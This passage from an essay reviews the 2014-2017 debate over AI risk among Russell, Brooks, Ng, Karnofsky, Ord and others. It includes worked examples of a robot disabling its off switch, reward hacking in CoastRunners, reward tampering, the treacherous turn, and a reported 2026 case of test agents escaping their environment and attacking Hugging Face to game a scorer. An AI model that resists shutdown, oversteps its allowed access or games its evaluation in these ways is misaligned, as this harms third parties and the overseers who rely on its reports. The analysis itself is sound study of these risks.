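Russell made that case in November 2014 in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment on Lanier's talk for Edge. The title comes from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the idea that makes something possible may come only hours after an authority calls it impossible, whereas Brooks had written of centuries. The example makes Russell's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because physicists did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942.

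*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that Russell saw no need to prove that AI would end the world. He asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility was "more-than-infinitesimal". (CSER is a research centre in Cambridge that Russell advised.) An argument could meet this low standard without establishing how likely the disaster is. Russell also granted that many arguments for concern were bad, especially those based on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He complained that many contributors to the discussion seemed to be answering those arguments and ignoring the better ones.

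The better argument was about machines that make capable decisions. Russell saw two problems with them: the machine's objective may not match what people value, and the machine will tend to protect itself and acquire resources to achieve that objective. He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He added that a capable machine connected to the internet, and through it to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure, could have irreversible effects.

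His argument did not depend on malice. The field's ordinary work was making machines better at decisions, whatever the objective, and companies and governments were already spending billions a year on it.

Stuart Russell opposed regulating basic research, which he thought neither feasible nor sensible given the benefits. He wanted researchers to aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values rather than pure intelligence. Even fairly simple machines that work among people would need some of this alignment, he argued, and researchers should treat it as part of AI, much as physicists treat containment as part of fusion research. Brooks had ended his essay by urging people to get on with inventing better AI. Both men therefore wanted AI research to continue, though Brooks did not propose proving that machines' values matched human ones.

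### The robot that leaves people out

Russell's central point concerns a machine whose objective omits something that people care about. A small invented example shows how it works.

A robot carries goods around a warehouse. It has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, s, and clearance from people, c, so s + c = 10. Its designers tell it to maximise s, so it sets s = 10 and c = 0.

Suppose the true value to the people in the warehouse is s + 4√c, so the first bit of clearance is worth a lot and each further bit is worth less. Substituting s = 10 − c gives 10 − c + 4√c. This is greatest when the value gained from slightly more clearance equals the value lost from slightly less speed, which happens when 2/√c = 1, so c = 4. The best choice is s = 6 and c = 4, worth 6 + 8 = 14. The robot's choice is worth only 10, though it involved no malice and no miscalculation.

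Suppose the robot starts at the best setting and then becomes able to shift effort from clearance to speed, one unit at a time.

| Speed s, which is also the robot's score | Clearance c | True value, s + 4√c |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 14.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 13.93 |
| 8 | 2 | 13.66 |
| 9 | 1 | 13.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 |

The robot's score improves with every step. The people lose almost nothing on the first step, but they lose more on the last than on all the others combined. If a weak robot could manage only the first step, its designers would see that it was faster and could easily miss the loss of half a per cent. They might then sell a stronger version with the same objective.

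The obvious fix in this example is to put c into the objective or forbid the robot from going below c = 4. Engineers add such safeguards all the time. Baxter, for instance, stopped when it hit someone because people at Rethink Robotics had thought of that. Russell worries that nobody can list everything that matters, and that a more capable machine can affect more of the things missing from the list. The example shows only that a good optimiser pushes in a harmful direction when its objective leaves something out, so it cannot settle whether he is right. The amount of harm depends on what the designers forgot and how much the machine can affect.

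Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point in their textbook with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designers score it by the amount of dirt it picks up, it scores highest by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Russell later based more of his argument on existing software. *Book Review* (2020), on his book *Human Compatible*, says he starts with Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, then moves on to the far future. In each case he attributes the problem to a system that pursues one easily described quantity when people wanted something more complicated.

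### Instrumental goals

A robot that drives too close to people is merely a nuisance if someone can turn it off. Russell's argument that AI could threaten humanity therefore also depended on his second problem, the tendency of capable machines to protect themselves and gather resources. Muehlhauser had already argued for this tendency in his reply to the Edge discussion. MIRI published that reply shortly before Russell posted his own.

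Muehlhauser was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had accused the pessimists of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Pinker thought that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and that the goals come from somewhere else, so a brilliant machine need not want to dominate anyone. Muehlhauser agreed, but gave the example of a machine that calculates as many digits of pi as possible. It has no interest in people, but like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it could calculate more digits if it had more resources and nobody could change its goal. Muehlhauser made an exception for a machine that trusts the people who want to change it, but he doubted that a superhuman machine would trust us.

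Bensinger agreed with Pinker that two machines may have unrelated final goals, but argued that this does not mean the things they seek along the way are also unrelated.

The warehouse robot also illustrates this. Suppose someone will switch it off before it starts with probability p, in which case it scores 0. The robot can disable the switch, but the effort lowers its score by 1. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 10 × (1 − p). If it disables the switch, it scores 9. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever p is above 10%. The robot would do so because that leads to more speed, even though its designers wrote nothing about survival.

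This calculation depends on several assumptions. The robot has to know that it has a switch, understand what happens when someone presses it, and be able to interfere. It also has to choose between whole plans by their expected score, which a Roomba does not do. And its objective must have no natural end, because a machine that stops once it has done a modest job well enough has much less use for extra computers. Muehlhauser knew this objection and referred readers to Bostrom's book for an answer. His claim that taking over the world serves "almost any goal" therefore applies to machines that maximise something without limit and can plan very far ahead. The argument leaves open whether engineers will never build such a machine or will build one without noticing.

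### What survives of Brooks's case

Brooks's requirements about understanding people and acting in the world hold up rather well without the premise about malice. A machine with a terrible objective but no ability is broken rather than dangerous. Russell's argument applies to "sufficiently capable" systems, and Bensinger likewise assumed that the machine would still work despite the gap between what its programmers meant and what they wrote. Both therefore needed the competence that Brooks thought was so far off. On this reading, his list describes what a dangerous machine must be able to do, whether or not it has intentions.

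Lanier made a political argument from the physical requirement. He imagined a small, cheap assassination drone that anyone could print at home. It would make little difference, he argued, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent the drones out. He thought the danger lay in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the world, and that talk of AI distracted people from the hard job of controlling actuators. Muehlhauser replied that this was like saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators and not our intelligence. Lanier is right that it is easier to keep a program away from a drone factory than to find out what the program might do with one. But in 2014 many actuators already took orders over a network, and a program that can send email or make payments can ask or pay people to act for it, so Brooks's insistence on dexterous robots looks too narrow.

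The idea that engineers would notice a badly behaved machine and fix it is also worth keeping. Brooks implied this by treating AI as ordinary engineering, and LeCun said it outright. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only through "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and a complete disregard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. LeCun marked the post as not really serious, but Muehlhauser reasonably took the joke to be its second part, which proposed a specialised AI whose only job would be to destroy the evil one.

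He answered that he also thought the danger was decades away, and that he did not know anyone who worried about a malevolent AI. The worry was about instrumental goals that happen to harm people. This addresses LeCun's remark that someone would have to design the machine to be malevolent, but it barely addresses the point about brakes, that competent people would not keep building a machine that behaves badly.

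One answer is that early losses can be too small to notice, as they are in the warehouse table. A fault that becomes serious only at a higher level of ability may pass every test at a lower one. Another answer is commercial. Bensinger quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that researchers usually make a new capability work first and secure it afterwards, partly because security brings in no money. Still, cars do have brakes, and LeCun's comparison fairly describes what usually happens with a technology whose failures are visible and leave people alive to learn from them. Russell and Bostrom were worried about a failure that might go unseen or leave no one alive to learn from it.

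### Tools and agents

Brooks called AI a tool because the machines of his day had no intentions. Two years earlier, Holden Karnofsky had argued more carefully that even a very intelligent machine could remain a tool if its makers chose to build it that way. Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which hoped to work out safe goals for a superintelligent machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best people had checked the goals beforehand. He proposed that engineers avoid the problem by giving the machine no such goals.

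Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver may ignore. He described two programs that both start by calculating, from the available data, which action A would do most to increase some quantity P. A tool then displays A, with the reasons for it and its likely effects, while an agent carries A out. In nearly all software the calculation is separate from the execution, so a programmer can leave out the execution. He argued that such a program has no motive to deceive its user, and that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error.

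In the warehouse, a tool would display "s = 10, c = 0" and wait for approval. A supervisor would see that the clearance was zero and refuse. This makes the system safer even if the programmers wrote the wrong objective, but only if the screen shows the clearance. If they forgot about clearance when they wrote the objective, they may also have left it off the screen, and the supervisor would see only an impressive speed.

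In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes that objection and several others. He thinks people will check a tool less and less as they come to trust it, in the way that some drivers follow their navigation wherever it leads. His main argument is that customers do not want tools. For example, they want the profit from holding a share for a few microseconds, not excellent advice on which share to buy.

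Speed makes this worse. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast, however much the computer improves. A trading firm that keeps the person loses to one that has removed them. Gwern thinks this helps explain what happened to Knight Capital, an American firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty trading software made millions of unintended decisions. Bensinger uses the same disaster as an example of harm without malice. It is a good example, although the cause was a fault in the code, and nobody has suggested that the software found a clever way to satisfy a badly chosen goal.

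Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to examine next and how long to think about a problem, and it can always choose to do nothing, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well as a tool. The record on this is mixed. Language models gained much of their ability from training to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world. In that respect, Karnofsky was right to expect that intelligence would first come in the form of a tool.

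But a programmer can easily turn such a model into an agent. A program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats. Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution are separate steps, but that separation also lets anyone add execution to a model that only calculates. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger way for a tool to become an agent. When someone asks a tool for the best plan, the AI itself is an especially valuable resource, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work.

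Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents to outrun their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was to stop them. Most of the companies that built agents did so to meet demand, and were not reckless in the sense he meant. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, gives the same explanation, that companies try to make their systems act as agents because users want it. It also claims that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective, which is harder to verify. The commercial explanation is plain from the products on sale in 2026, which include agents that write and run software, operate a web browser and work through long assignments without a person approving each step.

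Such an agent is still a tool in the everyday sense, since a customer pays for it and tells it what to do, but it is no longer a tool in Karnofsky's sense, which is the one that offered some protection.

### Two cases

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the program's objective, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

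This is a real program with the same problem as the warehouse robot. Points take the place of the robot's speed, and the designers left out finishing the race. Nobody could plausibly attribute malice or experience to the program. But it found the lagoon by trial and error in a game, it had no notion of an off switch, and anyone watching the screen could see that something had gone wrong. LeCun could fairly have cited it too, as an example of engineers spotting a silly objective before it did any harm.

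The events of July 2026 were more serious. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several models OpenAI was testing as agents on computer-security tasks got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

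Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes a long joint effort by the agents to get that program to accept results they had not properly earned.

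If this reading is right, the agents were pursuing a good score, and that objective left out something people cared about, the security of a company that had no part in the test. "Motive" here only has to mean what the behaviour was aimed at. The investigators could explain a break-in at a real company without finding hatred or experience in the agents. The case also counts against Brooks's demand for dexterous hands, because the agents did everything through computers. And it weakens the assumption that makers will notice in time, since the victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

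There are reasons for caution about it. Three people had six days to infer the agents' aims from records of what the agents wrote and did, and such records may mislead. The tests were about breaking into software, so OpenAI had asked for some of the skills that the agents then misused. The agents sought a better score by forbidden means, which falls short of the open-ended pursuit of resources that Muehlhauser described. They were also far from superintelligent, and OpenAI could contain them once it knew what they were doing, whereas Bostrom and Russell had worried about machines that people could no longer contain.

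## Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

In his best-known remark, Andrew Ng compared the danger of machines turning against people with overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that machines might do this one day, but he did not see how anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. If he was right, even someone who accepted everything Russell wrote about badly chosen objectives had no reason to start work in 2015.

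### How the wording changed

The earliest known version comes from the Fusion interview of February 2015. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, colonists there might be dying of pollution, and someone might ask how he could not care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said an AI that turned evil was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

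This is a mild claim, because Ng was explaining how he spent his own time and admitting that he did not know how to make progress. Anyone could have answered him by suggesting a problem to work on. Some readers of the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* noticed this. The original title had Ng "dissing" the concerns, and the person who posted it changed the verb after others objected. One reader pointed out that Ng's objection, that he saw no fruitful open problem, was separate from the usual disagreements about dates and about a machine's goals. Another thought that the comments Ng posted with the interview on Google+ were more dismissive than the interview itself. Muehlhauser labelled his own reply to Ng "timelines" and "malevolence confusion", and neither label covers the objection about fruitful problems.

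In March 2015 Ng spoke at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia. The blurb for his talk, reproduced in JetsonHacks' *GTC 2015 Keynotes* (2015), included a complaint about hype linking deep learning to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". A personal blog, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), quotes another 2015 remark in which he granted that "there could be a race of killer robots in the far future" and again gave Mars as his reason for not working on the problem.

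Ng took a harder line in early 2016, when he answered the Quora question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* He compared worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, exclaiming that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He was also no longer talking only about his own time, and wrote that fears of killer AI were already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". Calling the threat a phantom dismissed it more fully than the Mars comparison did, since crowding on Mars in a few hundred years would be a real problem that somebody would have to solve.

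Ng was milder again that March at a conference in San Francisco. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he repeated the comparison but said, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this," though he did not want to sit on one. A year later, at Stanford's business school, he said the worry was only "a little bit like" overpopulation on Mars, according to Lynch (2017).

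Others changed the line when they repeated it. An article in Scientific American calls it a jab at Musk and has Ng say that "we have not even set foot on the planet yet". The *Superintelligence FAQ*, written by someone on the other side of the argument, attributes it to "Facebook's Andrew Ng", although he worked for Baidu.

*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out" and contrasts it with an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Ng's comparison does not suit those weapons, because a weapon can pick its own targets without much intelligence, let alone superintelligence, and engineers could build one long before anybody lived on Mars. "Killer robots" can mean either autonomous weapons or superintelligent machines, which is a good reason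 to prefer the Quora wording when the subject is superintelligence.

### Where the comparison fits

Anyone planning for overpopulation on Mars in 2015 would have had to guess how the settlers would live, what they would eat and who would govern them. Most of those guesses would probably have been wrong, and the plan would have been useless. Ng could fairly say the same of anyone trying to write safety software for a superintelligent machine without knowing how it would work.

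In 2015 companies and governments were spending billions of dollars to make machines more capable, but nobody was spending billions to fill Mars with people. Ng himself ran a laboratory for one of those companies. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell says Ng's line appeals to the feeling that nobody would even try to move billions of people to Mars. He suggests comparing AI research with a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

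Russell's version better identifies who causes the problem, since the people who plan the journey could also prepare for it. But everybody knows that Mars has no breathable air and that settlers would have to bring or make their own, whereas in 2015 nobody knew whether superintelligence would be deadly or how to prevent that. A fairer comparison might be an expedition to a planet whose atmosphere nobody has measured. The travellers could not yet design their equipment, but they would have every reason to measure the air before they left.

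Crowding also develops slowly. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a million, and its inhabitants could watch the trend for generations before it hurt them. Ng's comparison depends on the unstated assumption that people would have similar warning of dangerous AI, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### The argument in four steps

Ng never set out his reasoning formally. Put together from the different versions, it runs like this:

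1. The machines that people fear are very far off.
2. Nobody can do anything useful about them before the technology exists.
3. There will be enough time once the technology is closer.
4. Until then, the same effort does more good elsewhere.

The estimate of "hundreds of years" gets most of the attention, but a long timeline alone does not justify waiting. Russell gives the hypothetical example of a large asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take. This is a good answer to someone who ignores a problem merely because it is 50 years away, but a weaker one to Ng's remark in the Fusion interview. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and engineers already understand rockets, so they would know how to work on a defence productively.

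### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how the steps depend on each other. All the numbers are invented, and the assumptions are these:

- Making superintelligence safe takes 15 years of research at full value, by a fixed number of researchers.
- A clear warning comes 5 years before the machine does, and everything the researchers do after the warning counts in full.
- A year of research before the warning is worth only a fraction, f, of a year of research after it.
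- Research begins in 2015 and never stops.

If the machine arrives in year A, the warning comes in year A − 5. The researchers, who started in 2015, have then been working for A − 2020 years. By the time the machine arrives, they have done f × (A − 2020) + 5 years' worth of work. They need 15, so they finish in time only if f × (A − 2020) is at least 10.

| Value of early work, f | Earliest arrival for which they finish in time | Years' worth of work done by 2050 if the machine arrives then (15 needed) |
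|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2040 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2060 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 2120 | 8 |
| 0 | Never | 5 |

The most-cited AI scientists in the survey that Muehlhauser quoted gave 2050 as their median date. To finish by then, researchers who started in 2015 would need early work to be worth at least a third as much as later work. Starting later would delay every date in the middle column by the same amount, so if nobody had begun until 2025, each date would be ten years later.

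Ng's own dates give a very different result. Suppose the machine arrives in 2215 and f is 0.25. The researchers would then need 40 years before the warning, so they could safely wait until 2170. Under these assumptions, Ng is right that people in 2015 had better things to do.

A lower f makes each early year of work less useful, but it also means the researchers need more of those years. If early work is worth only a twentieth of later work, they need 200 years of it before the warning, so for an arrival in 2215 they should have begun in 2010. If f is zero, meaning Ng is completely right that nobody can do anything useful beforehand, they cannot finish in time, because the five years after the warning are not enough. His second step is therefore reassuring only together with his third, that there will be enough time later. With 15 years' warning instead of five, nobody would have to start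 early.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the number of researchers stays fixed. A clear warning would surely bring in more money and people. If three times as many researchers could work without hindering one another, they would do 15 years' worth of work in the last five, and early research would be unnecessary. Ng could reasonably have replied that societies normally deal with emergencies this way.

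### Ord on which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to human survival, had considered this kind of trade-off seven months before the Fusion interview. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated 3 July 2014, he asks which kinds of work benefit from being done early and which from being done late. His view was close to Ng's on one important point.

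Ord said people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years on one method for making AI safe may find out that AI was not the biggest danger, or that she worked on the wrong part of it. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. For these reasons, he thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. In the example above, that puts f below 0.1 and the earliest safe arrival after 2120. The figure is a guess, but it comes from someone who took the danger seriously.

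He drew a different conclusion from Ng because he thought other kinds of work were worth more if done early. One is choosing a direction, since a group heading the wrong way loses more the longer it continues. Another is acquiring lasting skills or influence, for the same reason that people usually go to university at the start of a career. A third is recruiting people to a cause, since an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned, however, that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. He thought it plausible that early work of these kinds was worth ten times as much as the same labour used otherwise.

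This changes the example quite a lot, because f can be greater than 1 for some kinds of work. Suppose a few people spend the years before the warning training others, so that three times as many competent researchers are ready when it comes. Those researchers could then finish the job in the last five years even if all the technical research before the warning had been worthless.

It works only if the research divides neatly among many people. A builder cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers there are. If the research has many stages that must be completed in order, some of it has to start early. Ord said he was least certain about this consideration, and noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. That favours Ng, since it is shorter than even the five years in the example.

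Ord recommended spending the next ten years mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the specific research to the decades after that. He made exceptions for early technical research that people might need to find out whether the danger was credible at all, or to convince universities that the subject was respectable. This is perhaps the best answer to Ng's remark that he did not know how to work on the problem, since a person who does not know how to make progress can still work on finding out whether anybody could.

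Ord based the schedule on the forecasts of the time, which led him to expect 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI. A shorter wait would mostly cut into the later decades that he reserved for specific research. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord stresses that there is not enough evidence to determine when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people plan their work together. A group can sensibly have some members prepare for an early date and others for a late one. Ng could stay out of safety research under such a plan, but his complaint about misallocated resources would not fit it.

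### Can anyone study a machine that does not exist?

The best example in favour of Ng's second step comes from an opponent, the blogger Scott Alexander. His 2015 essay "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work", published on his site Slate Star Codex, replied to his own readers rather than to Ng. Many of them accepted that superintelligence would come eventually and be dangerous, but did not see the point of working on the problem now. They had argued about the history of computer security. Alexander wrote that if Alan Turing had tried to stop hackers in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies.

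Alexander was more than 95% confident that human-level AI would come if humanity survived, that it would lead to something far more capable, and that our existence would then depend on that machine's goals. He was only about 50% confident that people could already do useful research on those goals. He thought the critics had the wrong kind of research in mind. Researchers were trying to find problems that affect large classes of machines, whatever their details, rather than write a program that engineers could load into an AI in 2075.

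The first of his three examples concerns machines that learn from a reward. People with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press the button that activates them thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine built to cure cancer, with a counter that records how much cancer it has cured, could likewise get the highest possible reward by changing the counter.

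Another problem affects machines that choose by expected score, as in Russell's account. Suppose a stranger threatens such a machine with a loss of 10^15 points unless it hands over control, which would lower its score by 1,000 points. The machine assigns a probability of one in a billion to the threat being real. The expected loss from refusing is still 10^15 ÷ 10^9, or a million points, so the machine obeys. If that were not enough, the stranger could name a bigger number. Alexander traces the difficulty to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

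His last example is a machine that carries out orders too literally. If told to bring peace to the world, it might calculate that the surest way is to destroy all life.

Of these examples, the one about rewards has held up best. Alexander supported it with a story about a program that altered its own test score, which he remembered but could not find a link for. The boat in *CoastRunners* and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face have since behaved similarly. Neither case is as extreme as a machine that rewrites its own reward, but anyone who had read the essay would have recognized the pattern.

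The problem of huge threats matters for a machine that adds up the scores of all outcomes, which is not how the language models of 2026 choose their words. Literal-mindedness has turned out to be less of a problem than it seemed, since these models usually interpret ordinary requests as people intend them. Alexander had allowed for this, writing that a machine might well understand what people meant, but that its makers would still have to get it to act accordingly.

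So f probably varies with the kind of work. A detailed safety mechanism for a machine of unknown design could easily turn out to be worthless, like the locked box of punch cards, but a correct description of how learning from rewards goes wrong remains useful for as long as engineers train machines with rewards. At least some of the productive work Ng asked for was available in 2015, even if it looked more like philosophy than the engineering he was used to.

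### Will there be time later?

Ng's claim that there will be "plenty of time" is hard to reconcile with his remark, in his Quora answer, that his group and others were hoping for a breakthrough beyond the methods then in use, but that "none of us can predict when there will be one". Such a breakthrough could be a long way off, as he believed, but it could also come within a year, so nobody can promise that there will be time to prepare.

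Alexander gave several reasons for doubting that people could leave the work until the machines were nearly ready. One was that tests on weaker machines might mislead their makers. A machine that people can still switch off may do best by cooperating with them, and may behave differently once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this "the treacherous turn". If it is possible, a record of good behaviour counts for much less than engineers would normally think.

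He also thought that if machines could improve themselves, as Irving Good had suggested, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days or months instead of decades. In the worked example, that would leave researchers with effectively no warning. They would need f × (A − 2015) to be at least 15, so with f at 0.25, the earliest safe arrival moves from 2060 to 2075. The change is fairly small because the example included only five years of warning.

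His third reason was that hard problems take longer than people expect. In 1956, he wrote, leading researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. Philosophers had been thinking about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without a general solution. These examples are persuasive evidence that such work is hard to schedule, but they could also count against starting early, since another 25 years may not make much difference to a problem that has resisted 345 years of thought.

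In a talk subtitled on Amara, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued that learning from mistakes was a "lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and human-level AI, because people might get only one attempt. With earlier inventions, he said, safety measures came later, as the fire extinguisher did after fire and the seat belt did after the car. Before the Apollo 11 mission to the Moon, NASA had systematically thought through what could go wrong. Tegmark did not consider this scaremongering and said that people at MIT called it safety engineering.

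IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* describes him using the same argument against Yann LeCun, who had called such preparation premature because nobody knew what form a superintelligent AI would take. The Apollo comparison does not answer this objection very well. NASA's engineers were studying a rocket they had designed themselves, and they could test each part of it on the ground. They also learned from a fire that killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967, and they redesigned the spacecraft before anybody flew in it. The comparison suits a company about to train or release a particular AI system much better than it suits the researchers of 2015.

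Events since then support both sides to some extent. Language models improved gradually, and researchers have had several years to study systems that misbehave while people can still contain them, which is roughly the warning Ng expected. But that warning did not come centuries before capable machines, and companies kept making the systems more capable while researchers studied them.

### Better uses of the effort

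The last step of Ng's argument is the most reasonable if read as a statement about himself. He was good at building speech recognition and running a laboratory, and he thought the loss of jobs to automation was a more pressing problem. He had no obligation to spend his time on safety research. His March 2016 remark about committees is consistent with this reading, since it leaves other people free to study what he would rather not.

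Ng's comparison was less convincing as advice to everyone else, because so few people were working on the risks of AI. Alexander pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as the world had ever spent on those risks. After Musk donated $10 million for safety research, some people in the field said that money was no longer their main difficulty. Even if Ng was right that most of this work would come to nothing, society could waste only a small amount of money on it. It could still waste public attention, and Ng may have been more worried about robots distracting politicians than about the money spent on research.

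### Ng in 2023

By 2023 many more people were taking the danger seriously. In May of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Ng had once taught at Stanford, signed a letter about "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", along with about 375 scientists, academics and business leaders. The blog post about Mars being suddenly overpopulated noted that Ng had not signed an earlier letter calling for a pause in AI development, and raised the question of whether he was embarrassed about his prediction.

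SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports an interview Ng gave to the Australian Financial Review that October. He said that two bad ideas, that AI could wipe out humanity and that licensing should be burdensome, had combined to produce the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring developers to have a licence. He thought this would crush innovation, though he supported "thoughtful regulation". He also accused some large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anybody can download and adapt.

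In 2015 Ng thought the danger was too far off for him to work on, and in 2016 he thought it was a distraction for policy makers. Now he objected to a specific law that people might pass because of it, and the remarks that SiliconANGLE quotes do not mention Mars or centuries. A person could agree with him that licences might harm small companies and still want a great deal of safety research. His earlier reason for not doing that research, that he did not know how to, is not a reason against licences.

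Musk replied that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not "some startup in a garage". This answers part of Ng's complaint, since a rule covering only the largest clusters would leave most small developers alone. That exemption would not help a small company that relied on a large company's open models if the rule stopped the large company from releasing them.

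Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took the accusation about motives personally. He wrote that Ng was calling the risk of extinction a "big-tech conspiracy", and pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about that risk. Leaving Google is good evidence that Hinton was sincere, but Ng's charge was against companies, and some of them could exploit a fear that Hinton sincerely held. Neither man's account of the other side's motives settles whether the fear is justified.

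## What the early safety work produced

In February 2015, Ng told Fusion that he did not know how to work productively on an AI that turned evil. A non-profit organisation in Boston was already inviting researchers to send in ideas and offering to pay for the best ones. Research published over the next seven years makes it possible to check whether he was right.

### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose president was Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Leading AI researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Their agreement persuaded Musk to give $10 million. Even sceptics had little against such research in principle. According to a review by Alexander, summarised in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), both sceptics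 and worried researchers wanted a few bright people to start on preliminary work.

FLI would not fund work that only made AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more advanced than it was at the time. It expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's AI safety grants. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners and planned to give them about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker then part of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would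 otherwise go unfunded.

The biggest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 went to a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The others averaged about $140,000 each. AI Impacts, which studies when human-level AI might arrive, got $49,310, enough for one part-time researcher for a year, according to Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015). Three teams worked on machines that learn people's preferences by observing them. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. Another project tried to model the choice Ord had written about between safety work for the near future and for the distant future.

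By the spring of 2017 the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives these figures, which FLI reported to it as co-funder. They show that many people could find work to do, but they don't measure how useful the papers were.

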